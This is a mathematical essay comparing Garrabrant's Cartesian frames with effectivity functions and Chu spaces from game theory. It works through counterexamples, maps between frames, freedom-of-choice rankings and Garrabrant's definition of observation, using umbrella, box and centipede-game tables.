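Pauly wanted to drop Peleg's assumption of citizens' sovereignty, that all the players together can force any non-empty set of outcomes. In the processes he modelled, each state of the world has its own game form, whose outcomes are the possible next states, and most states can't be reached in one step from any given state. He instead required only that all the players together can force a set of outcomes X unless the outcome is bound to fall outside X. He called effectivity functions that satisfy this and the other standard conditions playable, and stated that they are exactly the ones that come from game forms.

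Goranko and colleagues found a counterexample with one player and the natural numbers as outcomes. The player can force the outcome into any infinite set of numbers, but not into any finite set. Whatever the player does, the outcome will lie in every set that leaves out only finitely many numbers, so the coalition with no members counts as forcing each of those sets.

This function is playable. Superadditivity holds, for instance, because removing finitely many numbers from an infinite set leaves an infinite set. But no game form can produce it, because each strategy in a one-player game form leads to one outcome, say 7, so the player can force the finite set {7}.

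Pauly's proof fails for the empty coalition. Like Peleg's, his construction lets a coalition force a set when all its members name that set, and the empty coalition has no members to name one. Goranko and colleagues repaired the theorem by adding the condition that whenever all the players together can force X, they can force some single outcome in X. They call playable functions that satisfy this condition truly playable, and prove that these are exactly the ones that come from game forms. When there are finitely many outcomes, every playable function is truly playable, so Pauly's original statement holds in that case.

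The correction did not affect Peleg's theorem, since players who can force every non-empty set of outcomes can force each individual outcome. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) derives the corrected result from Peleg's older theorem. The main step is to discard the outcomes that can't occur, as when trimming W to the image of a frame.

Frames always satisfy the extra condition, even when W is infinite, because each cell holds a single world. Goranko and colleagues also show that adding a player, the "decider", who settles whatever the others leave open, makes any playable function realisable without changing the powers of any non-empty coalition of the original players. A frame doesn't need a decider, because its environment already includes everything that could settle what the agent leaves open.

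*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* often abbreviates the list of sets an agent can ensure by giving only the smallest ones. This does not always work in infinite frames. Goranko and colleagues describe a two-player case in which each player can rule out any finite set of numbers but nothing more. There are no smallest sets in this case, because removing one more number from any set a player can ensure leaves a smaller set that the player can also ensure.

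### Tables with missing cells

*Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over two-agent general concurrent game frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) relaxes three assumptions built into game forms: that everyone always has an action, that separate coalitions can freely combine their actions, and that a complete combination of actions leads to only one outcome. Keeping or dropping each assumption gives eight kinds of game, and for two agents the paper gives conditions that characterise which alpha powers can arise in each. When all three assumptions hold, the conditions are equivalent to true playability. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* (2026), extends the alpha result to any finite number of agents for the four kinds in which coalitions cannot always combine their actions freely.

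The free combination of actions is what makes a game form superadditive. Chen and colleagues recall an example by Li and Ju in which two people are in a room with one chair. Either may sit, but they cannot both sit:

| | b sits | b stands |
|---|---|---|
| **a sits** | – | only a is seated |
| **a stands** | b alone is seated | nobody is seated |

Each person can force an outcome in which he or she has the chair, and these two outcomes are incompatible. The argument from the shared entry fails because the row and the column meet in an empty cell.

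A Cartesian frame can't have an empty cell, because the function · assigns a world to every pair of an option and an environment. To model the chair as a frame, one has to replace "sits" with "tries to sit" and decide what happens if both people try. If a gets the chair in that case, b can no longer ensure a seat, although the table with the empty cell gave both people that power. Under the definition of a frame, then, the agent's choice never restricts which environments are possible.

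The relaxed theory still doesn't cover all of Garrabrant's empty frames. Chen and colleagues count an action as available only if it leads to some outcome, so no one can force the empty set in any of their eight kinds of game. The frame with neither rows nor columns matches a game that has ended, where no one has a move. But a frame with rows and no columns matches none of their games, because its agent can ensure even the empty set.

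## What does a frame keep that an effectivity function throws away?

An effectivity function lists what each coalition can force but leaves out the strategies, so quite different tables can have the same one. Pauly considered effectivity functions "too crude to capture all aspects of a situation" in which people interact, but thought they kept the essential information about power.

He illustrates the loss with two games that have the outcomes a, b and c. In the passing game, player 1 either ends the game with a or lets player 2 choose between b and c:

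| | 2 would choose b | 2 would choose c |
|---|---|---|
| **end with a** | a | a |
| **pass** | b | c |

In the offer game, player 2 moves first and offers player 1 a choice, either between a and b or between a and c:

| | 2 offers a or b | 2 offers a or c |
|---|---|---|
| **always take a** | a | a |
| **take c if offered, otherwise a** | a | c |
| **take b if offered, otherwise a** | b | a |
| **never take a** | b | c |

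In both games, player 1 can force {a} and {b, c}, player 2 can force {a, b} and {a, c}, and each can force any superset of a set they can force. Together they can force any outcome. The offer game gives player 1 an option that yields either a or c, but this adds nothing to the effectivity function, because player 1 can already force {a} and therefore {a, c}. Pauly points out that a player who prefers c to a may still want the option.

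Suppose player 1 ranks the outcomes c, a, b from best to worst, and player 2 ranks them b, c, a. In the passing game, player 1 expects player 2 to choose b and so ends the game with a, although both players prefer c to a. In the offer game, player 2 offers player 1 a choice between a and c, and player 1 takes c.

A strong equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no coalition can move to an outcome that all its members prefer. Abdou (1995), in *Nash and Strongly Consistent 2-Player Game Forms*, proved that whether a two-player game form has a strong equilibrium under all preferences doesn't depend on its effectivity function alone, and introduced a finer record, the joint effectivity structure. Pauly's games show why a finer record is necessary. Under the preferences above, the passing game has no strong equilibrium, because the only combination that neither player would change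 on their own gives a, and the two can jointly move to c. The offer game has a strong equilibrium under any preferences without ties. Player 1 takes the better outcome from each offer, and player 2 makes the offer whose result it prefers.

### Maps between frames

Garrabrant compares frames by means of maps, which take the whole table into account. A map from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) consists of two functions:

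- g takes each option a of C to an option g(a) of D;
- h takes each column f of D back to a column h(f) of C.

The two functions must satisfy a·h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and every f in F. If the agent of C chooses a and the environment of D is in state f, we get the same world whether we translate a into D or f into C. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* describes the map as an interface that lets the agent of C play D's game while still thinking that it is playing its own.

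Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the driver choosing between the seaside road and the highway discovers a country road that is fast and pretty in any weather:

| | rainy | cloudy | sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **country** | 6 | 6 | 6 |

There is a map from the frame with two roads to the frame with three. It takes each old road and each kind of weather to itself. Deleting one of the environment's columns also gives a map from the original frame to the smaller one. For example, we can delete the rainy column if the driver learns that it won't rain.

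In both cases the agent in the second frame is at least as strong as the agent in the first, and this holds for every map. Suppose there is a map (g, h) from C to D and the agent of C can ensure S. Then some row a of C lies inside S. For every column f of D, the entry g(a) ⋆ f equals a·h(f), which is in row a and therefore in S. So row g(a) lies inside S, and the agent of D can ensure S too.

The direction is reversed for the environment, so the environment of C can ensure everything that the environment of D can. If a column f of D lies inside T, every entry a·h(f) of column h(f) in C equals g(a) ⋆ f and is therefore in T.

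The converse fails, because the agent of D may be able to ensure everything that the agent of C can even when there is no map from C to D. Pauly's games are an example, with player 1 as the agent. One map from the passing game to the offer game takes "end with a" to "always take a", takes "pass" to "never take a", and matches the columns in order. But there is no map back. If h took both columns of the passing game to the same column of the offer game, the row (b, c) would become (b, b) or (c, c), and the passing game has neither row. If h took them to different columns, the row (a, c) would become (a, c) or (c, a), which are also missing from the passing game.

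An effectivity function records which one-row frames have maps into the agent's frame. For any set S of worlds, consider a frame with a single row that contains each world in S once. Its agent has no choice to make but is promised that the world will be in S. A map from this frame to C picks a row of C and matches each of its entries with the same world in S. Such a map exists exactly when some row of C lies inside S, which is when the agent of C can ensure S. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) adopts the existence of such a map as a definition of ensuring. Maps from frames with two or more rows also depend on which worlds the agent's different options produce in the same column.

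### Two boxes and three boxes

In Pauly's example, maps rank the two games because one includes everything in the other and more. Two frames can also have the same effectivity function with no map between them in either direction.

Someone hides a prize in one of two boxes, and the agent opens one box. Let x be the world in which the agent finds the prize and y the world in which it doesn't:

| | prize in 1 | prize in 2 |
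|---|---|---|
| **open 1** | x | y |
| **open 2** | y | x |

With three boxes, the table becomes:

| | prize in 1 | prize in 2 | prize in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **open 1** | x | y | y |
| **open 2** | y | x | y |
| **open 3** | y | y | x |

Every row and column of both tables contains both x and y, so neither the agent nor the environment can force anything alone except {x, y}. Together they can force either world. The two tables therefore have the same effectivity function.

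There is no map from the two-box frame to the three-box frame. The two rows of the two-box table are opposites, meaning that in every column one gives x and the other gives y. If there were a map (g, h), the rows g(open 1) and g(open 2) would have the same entries in each column f of the three-box table as "open 1" and "open 2" have in column h(f), so they would be opposites too. But the three-box table has no opposite rows, because any two different rows both give y when the prize is in the remaining box, and no row is its own opposite.

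There is no map in the other direction either. Transposing either table leaves it unchanged, and transposing both frames reverses the direction of any map between them. A map from three boxes to two would therefore give a map from two boxes to three, which we have just ruled out.

In *Information Transfer across Chu Spaces*, van Benthem (2000) shows that, for tables with only two possible entries, like these, maps preserve more than effectivity. They preserve the truth of flow formulas, which combine facts about what is or isn't in a cell using "and", "or", "for some row" and "for every column". If there is a map from C to D, every flow formula true of C is true of D. For finite tables the converse also holds, so if every flow formula true of C is true of D, there is a map from C to D.

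Alpha-effectivity has the form "for some row, every column", and beta-effectivity has the form "for every column, some row". But a flow formula can also mention several rows at once. The two-box frame has two rows such that in every column exactly one of them gives x, and the three-box frame has no such pair. The three-box frame has three rows such that in every column at least two of them give y, and the two-box frame has no such three rows, even if we count a row more than once.

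This difference would matter to an agent that could try both options, because it would be certain to find the prize among two boxes but not among three. The effectivity function omits the difference because it records only what one choice of row can guarantee.

The ordering by maps leaves something out too. Imagine a lamp that is stuck either on or off, and a bystander who can do nothing about it. The bystander's frame has one row, (on, off). Now add a third possible state in which the lamp works and the agent controls the switch:

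| | stuck on | stuck off | working |
|---|---|---|---|
| **switch on** | on | off | on |
| **switch off** | on | off | off |

There are maps in both directions between this frame and the bystander's. The map from the bystander's frame sends its single row to "switch on" and matches each column of the new frame with the bystander's column that has the same result in that row. The map back sends both switch positions to the bystander's only row, and the bystander's two columns to "stuck on" and "stuck off". By the test of maps, the two agents are equally strong, because the lamp might be stuck in either position. However, only one of them has a decision that can matter. The two frames are not biextensionally equivalent, since neither has duplicate rows or columns and they have different sizes.

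### Vannucci's game forms as Chu spaces

Frames are Chu spaces, and the economist Vannucci connected Chu spaces with game forms well before Garrabrant did. His *On Game Formats and Chu Spaces* (2004) argued that virtually all the formats game theorists use for games can be presented as Chu spaces. His 2007 journal article developed the idea, but included maps between different games only for coalitional games. His *Categories of Games and Chu Spaces* (2024) supplies maps for all the main formats.

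Vannucci sorts the formats by how much detail they give about the rules. Coalitional rules specify "who can do what", strategic rules add how, and extensive rules also add when. In this classification an effectivity function is coalitional and a frame is strategic, so a frame keeps the information about how that an effectivity function leaves out. Pauly's two games are the same in who can do what, but differ in how the players can do it.

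But the Chu space that Vannucci builds from a strategic game form is not the corresponding frame. He gives each complete combination of strategies its own row and each outcome its own column, and marks which outcome each combination produces. For the two-box game this gives:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| **open 1, prize in 1** | yes | no |
| **open 1, prize in 2** | no | yes |
| **open 2, prize in 1** | no | yes |
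| **open 2, prize in 2** | yes | no |

A frame keeps the two sides' choices separate, whereas here a single row's label contains both. This encoding works equally well for any number of players, and Vannucci can treat extensive games the same way by giving each complete play a row. Its drawback becomes clear when we look at the maps.

A map from a game form G to a game form G′ has a function f from outcomes of G to outcomes of G′, and a function g from combinations of strategies in G′ back to combinations in G. The map must satisfy the condition that g(s′) produces x exactly when s′ produces f(x). If both game forms have the same outcomes and f leaves each one unchanged, as in a comparison of frames over the same worlds, the condition is that s′ and g(s′) produce the same outcome.

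With outcomes held fixed, such a g exists exactly when every outcome reachable in G′ is also reachable in G. If g exists, g(s′) produces the same outcome in G that s′ produces in G′. Conversely, if every outcome reachable in G′ is reachable in G, we can let g take each s′ to any combination in G with the same outcome. Vannucci's maps also include a function between the sets of players, but the function on combinations doesn't have to be compatible with it, so a decision can pass from one player to another.

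The following three frames show how much this matters:

| Frame | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent decides** | x, x | y, y |
| **Two boxes** | x, y | y, x |
| **Environment decides** | x, y | x, y |

In each of the three frames, two of the four combinations lead to x and two lead to y. The frames are isomorphic in Vannucci's encoding because we can turn any one into any other by relabelling the combinations, even though the agent has complete control in one frame and no control in another.

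Garrabrant's maps put the three frames in order. One map goes from "environment decides" to "two boxes", taking both rows to (x, y) and leaving the columns alone. Another goes from "two boxes" to "agent decides". It takes both columns of "agent decides" back to "prize in 1", so the rows (x, y) and (y, x) become (x, x) and (y, y). No map goes the other way in either case, because the agent can ensure {x} in "agent decides" but not in "two boxes", and the environment can ensure {x} in "environment decides" but not in "two boxes".

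Vannucci also states that alpha-effectivity gives a functor from strategic to coalitional game forms, which requires every map between strategic game forms to yield a map between their effectivity functions. This requirement fails under his definitions. His coalitional encoding labels each coalition with a list of all the sets it can force. A map from one coalitional game form to another sends each coalition in the second back to a coalition in the first, and two coalitions in the second must have the same label exactly when their images in the first do.

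Let G be a game form in which the agent names any one of the four umbrella worlds and the weather has only one strategy. Let G′ be the umbrella frame in which the agent cannot see the weather. Both can reach the same four worlds, so there is a strategic map from G to G′. In G′, the four coalitions (the empty one, the agent, the weather, and the agent with the weather) all have different powers. In G, they have only two different powers, because the agent can force any of the four worlds with or without the weather, and the weather alone can force no more than the empty coalition can. Four different powers can't correspond to two, so there is no coalitional map from G to G′.

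### Ranking game forms by freedom of choice

Economists have also ranked game forms directly, to measure how much freedom a person has in society. *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context* (Bervoets 2006, published in 2007) starts from the observation that a person's freedom can change even when that person's own options stay the same. For example, if a new law lets the neighbours hunt in a forest, someone who likes to walk there at weekends can still do so, but may now be shot. Similarly, if a country that has permitted only traditional medicine lets doctors use modern treatments as well, patients have no new options but may live longer.

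Bervoets proposes two criteria that use only the preferences of the person whose freedom is in question. The Max criterion compares game forms by the best outcome that could occur for that person. The MaxMin criterion compares them by the best outcome that the person can guarantee, which is the best of the worst outcomes of each option.

Max depends only on which outcomes are reachable, like Vannucci's maps with outcomes held fixed. MaxMin depends only on effectivity, and applying it under every possible ranking of a finite set of outcomes recovers the comparison of ensurable sets exactly. Suppose C's agent can ensure S, and the preference ranking puts every world in S above every world outside it. C's agent can then guarantee a result at least as good as the worst world in S. If D ranks at least as high as C by MaxMin, D's agent can guarantee a result at least that good too, and every such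 result is in S, so D's agent can ensure S. Conversely, if D's agent can ensure everything that C's agent can, it can match any guarantee C's agent can make, whatever the preferences.

Bervoets (2009), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Predictability of Outcomes in an Interactive Setting*, counts outcomes instead of using preferences. The CardMin criterion is the number of possible outcomes for the option with the fewest, and the CardMax criterion is the number for the option with the most. Under both, a smaller number is better because it makes the result more predictable.

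One of his axioms implies that an option with the possible results (x, y) offers the same predictability as one with (x, y, y). These are exactly the rows of the two-box and three-box frames. Bervoets recognises that treating an option as a set instead of a list loses information, but argues that the loss is harmless here because the outcomes have no probabilities attached. That is reasonable for a measure of predictability. It also means that his criteria can't distinguish the two frames, whereas maps can:

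| Comparison | Two boxes and three boxes | Other people gain options | The agent gains options |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Max** | equal | never worse | never worse |
| **MaxMin** | equal | never better | never worse |
| **CardMin** | equal | never better | never worse |
| **CardMax** | equal | never better | never better |
| **Maps between frames** | not comparable | never better | never worse |

The last row follows from the definition of a map. Giving other people more options adds columns, and there is always a map from the frame with the extra columns to the frame without them. The ordering by maps therefore agrees with the walker's complaint but misses the patient's gain. It ranks the patient as weaker after the medical reform, because the patient can guarantee no more than before and faces more possibilities. Max gives the opposite result. A map is a good test of what an agent can do without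 relying on anyone, but not of how well off the agent is among people who may help.

Another measure of freedom, from *A new approach to procedural freedom in game forms*, ranks procedures by the outcomes a person can actively determine and those the person can actively exclude. In a frame, these correspond to the worlds w for which the agent can ensure {w} or prevent {w}, so they are part of the effectivity function. The agent can neither determine nor exclude any outcome, whether there are two boxes or three.

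Rommeswinkel's (2021) measure uses information about how people play as well as a game form. It is the mutual information between players' strategies and their outcomes, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the prize is equally likely to be in each box, the agent finds it with probability 1/2 in the two-box game and 1/3 in the three-box game, whichever box it opens. Knowing the agent's choice doesn't help predict the outcome, so the mutual information between them is zero in both games.

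Bervoets's criteria rank every pair of game forms, unlike maps, which leave some pairs unranked. A policymaker choosing between two laws may need a complete ranking. But a complete ranking must call many different situations equal, or order them by a rule that people can dispute, as Max and MaxMin do with the hunters and the doctors.

### Which parts are new?

The maps between frames, which Garrabrant and colleagues call one of the framework's "novel strengths", are mathematically much older than the framework. They are maps between Chu spaces, which go back to a construction from the 1970s. Lafont and Streicher (1991), in *Games semantics for linear logic*, had already described Chu spaces as games. Each game consists of a set of strategies, a set of co-strategies and a function that evaluates each pair, which are the rows, columns and entries of a frame. They used these games to interpret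 linear logic, which treats premises as resources that a proof uses up.

Lafont and Streicher proposed the name GAME_K for the collection of all such games with entries in a set K, together with the maps between them, according to *Preface* (de Paiva and Pratt, 2006), the introduction to a journal issue on Chu spaces. If K is the set W of possible worlds, this is exactly Garrabrant's collection of frames over W.

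Computer scientists had also used the existence of a map to show that one system can stand in for another. De Paiva and Pratt describe 1991 work by Brown, Gurr and de Paiva on Petri nets, which are diagrams of processes that run at the same time. The 1991 work used a variant of these maps with a weaker condition, and a map between two nets showed that one correctly simulated the other. In its example, a map showed that a message handler with error correction behaved like a simpler one designed on the assumption that there were no errors. This is close to Garrabrant's reading of a map as an interface through which one agent can play another's game.

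None of these works uses the maps to compare the power of agents in a game form. Lafont and Streicher studied logic, Brown and colleagues studied processes, and Vannucci applied Chu spaces to game forms without keeping track of who controls what. In 2009 Bervoets wrote that he knew of no way in the effectivity literature to compare game forms by individuals' effectivity. Garrabrant's ordering does this and also distinguishes cases with the same effectivity, such as the two boxes and the three. His contribution is to apply an existing kind of map to agents that face the same possible worlds. He later uses the same maps to define when one agent is a subagent of another.

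## Does effectivity theory say what an agent can observe?

An effectivity function does not determine what an agent can observe. Two tables can give the agent and the environment the same powers while the agent can observe rain in only one of them. Game theorists came close to Garrabrant's definition of observation in 1993, but they were studying how much of a game tree can be recovered from its table.

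### Observing as being able to respond

A frame has no sensors, so Garrabrant defines observation by what observing lets an agent do, such as taking an umbrella only if it rains.

In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, an agent can observe a set S of worlds if, for any two rows a₀ and a₁, there is some row a that satisfies two conditions in every column e:

- if a·e is in S, then a·e = a₀·e;
- if a·e is not in S, then a·e = a₁·e.

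Row a carries out the plan "if S, do a₀, and otherwise do a₁". The agent must have such a row for every ordered pair of rows.

Rain is the set {ur, nr}. When the agent can't see the weather, the umbrella matrix has only the rows (ur, us) and (nr, ns). Taking the umbrella in rain and leaving it in sun would need the row (ur, ns), which is missing, so the agent can't observe rain.

When the agent looks outside first, the rows are (ur, us), (nr, ns), (ur, ns) and (nr, us), which are all the ways to combine an entry from the rain column with one from the sun column. For any two rows, the table therefore contains a row with the rainy entry of the first and the sunny entry of the second, so the agent can observe rain. Garrabrant's slides build this table as a product of two one-column frames, one for rain and one for sun, with the environment choosing between them.

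Every agent can observe W and the empty set, because a₀ is the combined row for W and a₁ is the combined row for the empty set.

The sets an agent can observe are closed under complements and unions, but the sets it can ensure aren't closed under complements. If an agent can observe S, it can observe the complement of S, because we can swap a₀ and a₁. If it can observe both S and T, it has a row a₂ that follows a₀ in S and a₁ elsewhere, and another row that follows a₀ in T and a₂ elsewhere. The second row follows a₀ throughout S ∪ T and a₁ outside it, so the agent can observe S ∪ T. In contrast, either umbrella agent can ensure {ur, us, nr}, but neither can ensure its complement, {ns}.

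### An agent cannot observe what it controls

Some plans are impossible for any agent. Let S be {ur, us}, the worlds in which the agent has an umbrella. One such plan is "if I have an umbrella, do as I would without one, and otherwise do as I would with one". Whatever the agent does contradicts this plan, because the agent's own choice determines whether S holds.

Garrabrant proves in a lemma that if an agent can observe S, every column lies wholly inside S or wholly outside it. Suppose instead that some column e has entries a₀·e outside S and a₁·e inside S. Since the agent can observe S, some row a agrees with a₀ wherever a's own outcome is in S, and with a₁ wherever it is not. Then a·e is in S exactly when it is outside S, which is a contradiction.

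- If a·e is in S, it must equal a₀·e, which is outside S.
- If a·e is outside S, it must equal a₁·e, which is inside S.

Both cases are contradictory, so no such column exists.

The rain column is {ur, nr} and the sun column is {us, ns}, so the only sets that either umbrella agent could observe are the empty set, these two columns and W. The agent that sees the weather can observe all four. The other agent can observe only the empty set and W, so the lemma's condition is necessary but not sufficient.

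The lemma also implies that no agent can both observe and control the same set if the environment has at least one column. If the agent controls S, some row lies wholly inside S and another lies wholly outside it. Any column then has an entry inside S from the first row and an entry outside S from the second, so the agent can't observe S. The condition is needed because an agent with rows but no columns vacuously controls and observes every set.

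Similarly, if an agent can both ensure and observe S, then S is inevitable. One row lies inside S, so every column has an entry in S, and by the lemma every column lies wholly inside S.

Anything an agent can observe is either fixed in advance or under the environment's control. If the agent can observe S, and S is true in some columns and false in others, the environment can ensure S by choosing a column where it is true and prevent S by choosing one where it is false. An effectivity function records what the environment controls, so we can use it to identify some things the agent cannot observe.

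### Why a powerless agent observes everything

The bystander from earlier has a single row containing all four umbrella worlds. So a₀ and a₁ must both be that row, which carries out every conditional plan. The bystander can therefore observe every set of worlds, even if we imagine it blindfolded.

At the other extreme, we can merge the agent and the weather into a single agent that picks any of the four worlds. Its frame has four rows and one column, which contains all four worlds. By the lemma, the agent can observe only the empty set and W, although it can bring about any of the four worlds.

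| Frame over the four umbrella worlds | Sets the agent can control | Sets the agent can observe |
|---|---|---|
| **Bystander** | 0 | 16 |
| **Agent cannot see the weather** | 2 | 2 |
| **Agent sees the weather** | 4 | 4 |
| **Agent chooses the world** | 14 | 2 |

Garrabrant concedes that the two extremes are counter-intuitive. He answers that the theory concerns choices, and that the closest thing it has to an input is a fact on which the agent can condition its choice. An agent with one option does the same thing in every case, so it can condition that option on anything. An agent that can choose the world could make false whatever it was supposed to be observing.

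The same reasoning applies when an agent's choices matter in some columns but not in others. If we add the meteor column, in which every row gives m, to the matrix of the agent that sees the weather, the agent can observe {m}, even though it is never born in that world. All its rows agree in the meteor column, so it makes no difference which row the agent copies there.

Gaining an option can therefore stop an agent from observing something it could observe before. The agent that always takes its umbrella has one row, (ur, us), and can observe rain. If it gains the option (nr, ns) and nothing else, it can no longer observe rain, because it lacks the combined plans. By contrast, an agent that gains a row can still ensure every set it could ensure before. Observing a fact in Garrabrant's sense is thus closer to being able to condition all of one's options on it than to knowing it.

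### The same powers with and without observation

To show that effectivity can't express observation, start with the agent that sees the weather and add a third column:

| | r | s | depends on the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **always take it** | ur | us | ur |
| **never take it** | nr | ns | nr |
| **take it only in rain** | ur | ns | ns |
| **take it only in sun** | nr | us | us |

We can think of the new column as an environment where the weather depends on the agent's plan. It rains if the plan ignores the weather and is sunny if it doesn't. The agent still carries out its plan correctly in every cell.

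The new column doesn't change what anyone can force:

- Each new entry repeats a world already in its row, so the agent can ensure the same nine sets as before.
- The new column contains all four worlds. Choosing it ensures only W, which the environment could already ensure, so the environment keeps its seven sets.
- The agent and the environment together could already bring about any of the four worlds.

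The two tables therefore have the same effectivity function. But the third column contains two rainy worlds and two sunny ones, so by the lemma the agent can no longer observe rain. It can observe only the empty set and W, because any other set splits the third column.

The plan that fails is to follow "always take it" in rain and "never take it" otherwise. This requires the entries ur and ns in the first two columns, and only the row "take it only in rain" has both. In the third column that row gives ns, a sunny world, so it should match "never take it". But "never take it" gives nr there, and the entries differ because the two plans produce different weather.

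Two different lists of observable sets can go with the same effectivity function, so no formula can recover the list from the function. Beta-effectivity doesn't help, because the environment's alpha-effectivity already determines beta-effectivity. Tightness doesn't help either, because it depends only on what each side can force. Both tables are tight, but the agent in the three-column table can observe nothing of interest.

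For the agent with three columns, rain isn't observable under Garrabrant's definition, even though the agent looks outside before it acts. The definition treats the whole plan as the agent's choice, and in the third column that choice affects the weather. A fact that depends on the agent's choice in even one column isn't observable.

Maps between frames do distinguish the two tables. Deleting the third column gives a map from the three-column frame to the two-column frame, but there is no map back. Such a map would have to match the third column with either r or s:

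- If it matches r, the four rows must go to "always", "never", "always" and "never" in turn. In the sun column these give (us, ns, us, ns), which isn't a column of the two-column table.
- If it matches s, the rows must go to "only in sun", "only in rain", "only in rain" and "only in sun". In the rain column these give (nr, ur, ur, nr), which isn't a column of that table either.

The agent with three columns is therefore strictly weaker in the ordering by maps, although it can force just as much.

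### Information sets in a table

The closest precedent for Garrabrant's definition is in another part of game theory. An information set is a group of points in a game tree that the player about to move can't tell apart. Mailath, Swinkels and Samuelson (1993), in *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games*, started from two beliefs common among game theorists, that information sets matter for how people should play and that the reduced normal form contains everything that matters. These beliefs conflict because games with the same reduced normal form can have different information sets.

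Mailath and colleagues identified a property of information sets, strategic independence, that the reduced normal form does capture. They used it to define normal-form information sets, a table's counterparts to the information sets in a tree, and proved that the two are closely related. They could then adapt several standards of rational play from trees to tables.

The independence holds because a strategy consists of a separate choice at each information set. Suppose player 1 never forgets what it has known or done, and two of its strategies both allow play to reach a certain information set. Then player 1 can follow the first strategy from that information set on and the second everywhere else.

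For a table of worlds, we can write this as a condition on a set X of rows and a set Y of columns. Let X contain the rows that allow play to reach the information set, and Y the columns that do. Then

- for any two rows in X, some row in X has the same entries as the first row in every column of Y, and the same entries as the second row in every other column.

The combined strategy satisfies this condition. In a column of Y, play reaches the information set, because both original strategies make the same choices on the way there, and then proceeds as under the first strategy. In any other column, play never reaches the information set, so it proceeds as under the second.

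Garrabrant's definition also combines two rows into a third. It is the special case in which X contains every row and Y consists of the columns inside S. If an agent can observe S, then by the lemma every column lies wholly inside or wholly outside S, and the combined row matches a₀ on the columns inside S and a₁ on those outside. Conversely, if the columns divide this way and the condition holds for all the rows, the combined row is the one Garrabrant's definition requires.

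The two conditions differ in whether the agent must be able to combine all its rows, and in whether the fact observed is a set of worlds or a set of columns.

### A short centipede game

A centipede game is a tree in which two players take turns either to stop the game or to let it continue. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, use a short one. Player 1 may stop, which gives the outcome w₁. If player 1 continues, player 2 may stop, which gives w₂. If player 2 continues too, player 1 chooses between w₃ and w₄. After merging the two strategies in which player 1 stops at once, the table is:

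| | 2 stops | 2 continues |
|---|---|---|
| **stop** | w₁ | w₁ |
| **continue, then choose w₃** | w₂ | w₃ |
| **continue, then choose w₄** | w₂ | w₄ |

In the tree, player 1 knows at its second move that player 2 has continued. But if we treat the table as a frame with player 1 as the agent, player 1 can observe only the empty set and W. The world w₁ is in both columns, so an observable set must contain every world in the two columns or none of them.

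If player 1 gives up the option to stop, the remaining rows are (w₂, w₃) and (w₂, w₄), and {w₂} becomes observable, meaning that player 1 can now observe whether player 2 stopped. The first column lies inside {w₂} and the second outside it. Since the two rows agree in the first column, taking the first entry from one and the second entry from the other always gives one of the same two rows.

The condition on X and Y identifies this information set without changing the frame. Let X be the two rows in which player 1 continues, and let Y be the column in which player 2 continues. As we have just seen, any two rows in X combine into a row in X. The condition fails if X contains all three rows, because combining "stop" in the second column with "continue" in the first would require the row (w₂, w₁). In that row, player 1 continues if player 2 is going to stop and stops if player 2 is going to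 continue, so player 1 would have to know player 2's move before player 2 makes it.

A player reaches a later information set only by making certain earlier choices, so strategies that rule it out shouldn't count in a test of what the player knows there. Restricting the test to X excludes them. Garrabrant's definition includes them, so it counts as observable only what the agent can respond to with all its options still open. He makes this point about an agent whose rows cover a calendar year, for which the observable facts are those it can condition its choices on when it first acts, at the start of the year.

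Player 2 has only one decision, so Garrabrant's definition works for player 2 without restriction. With player 2 as the agent, the rows are (w₁, w₂, w₂) and (w₁, w₃, w₄). They agree in the first column, where player 1 stops, and w₁ appears in no other column. Player 2 can therefore observe {w₁}, that is, whether player 1 stopped.

Effectivity doesn't determine what player 1 can observe later, either. Adding a third column, (w₁, w₂, w₄), to the centipede table lets player 2 stop or continue depending on player 1's plan. Each entry repeats a world in its row, and the new column contains both worlds of the first column, so neither side's powers change. Their powers also stay the same if the column is added after player 1 gives up the option to stop, but the column then contains both w₂ and w₄, so player 1 can no longer observe {w₂}.

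### Worlds, columns and payoffs

The difference between sets of worlds and sets of columns matters when the worlds leave out what the agent sees. Let the agent in the two-box game see where the prize is before it opens a box:

| | prize in 1 | prize in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **always open 1** | x | y |
| **always open 2** | y | x |
| **open the box with the prize** | x | x |
| **open the empty box** | y | y |

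The condition holds with X as all four rows and Y as the first column, since the table contains every combination of entries. Under Garrabrant's definition, however, the agent can observe only the empty set and W. The worlds x and y specify whether the agent finds the prize but not where the prize was, and both worlds appear in both columns. If we used four worlds that also specified the location, the agent could observe the location. Garrabrant accepts that what an agent can observe depends on how finely we describe the world.

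Payoffs introduce a different complication. As Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger explain, Mailath and colleagues showed that ties between payoffs in a reduced normal form reflect structures in the tree such as information sets, but some ties are coincidences. In one of their examples, player 1 must stop, go left or go right at the start, and player 2 learns only whether player 1 stopped:

| | 2 stops | 2 continues |
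|---|---|---|
| **stop** | w₁ | w₁ |
| **left** | w₂ | w₃ |
| **right** | w₅ | w₄ |

Player 1 never moves again, so it can't respond to player 2. The table of worlds also shows this. Even after player 1 gives up stopping, it can't observe {w₂, w₅}, because that would require the row (w₂, w₄), which the table lacks. But if both players are indifferent between w₂ and w₅, the payoffs are the same as in the centipede. The condition on X and Y, applied to payoffs, would then give player 1 a second information set that this tree doesn't have.

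Using worlds removes such coincidences but doesn't guarantee that a player learned anything. Suppose player 1 in the centipede continues and, at the same time, seals its choice between w₃ and w₄ in an envelope that is opened only if player 2 continues. If the worlds don't record what was in an unopened envelope, the table is the same as the centipede table. So {w₂} is still observable once player 1 gives up the option of stopping, even though player 1 made all its decisions before player 2 moved.

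This is compatible with how game theorists use the term. *Conditional dominance in games with unawareness* (2023) describes normal-form information sets as subsets of strategies for which some extensive-form game has the given normal form and corresponding information sets. Such a game only has to exist, and the players may have been playing a different one with the same normal form.

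## Can the order of moves be recovered from the matrix?

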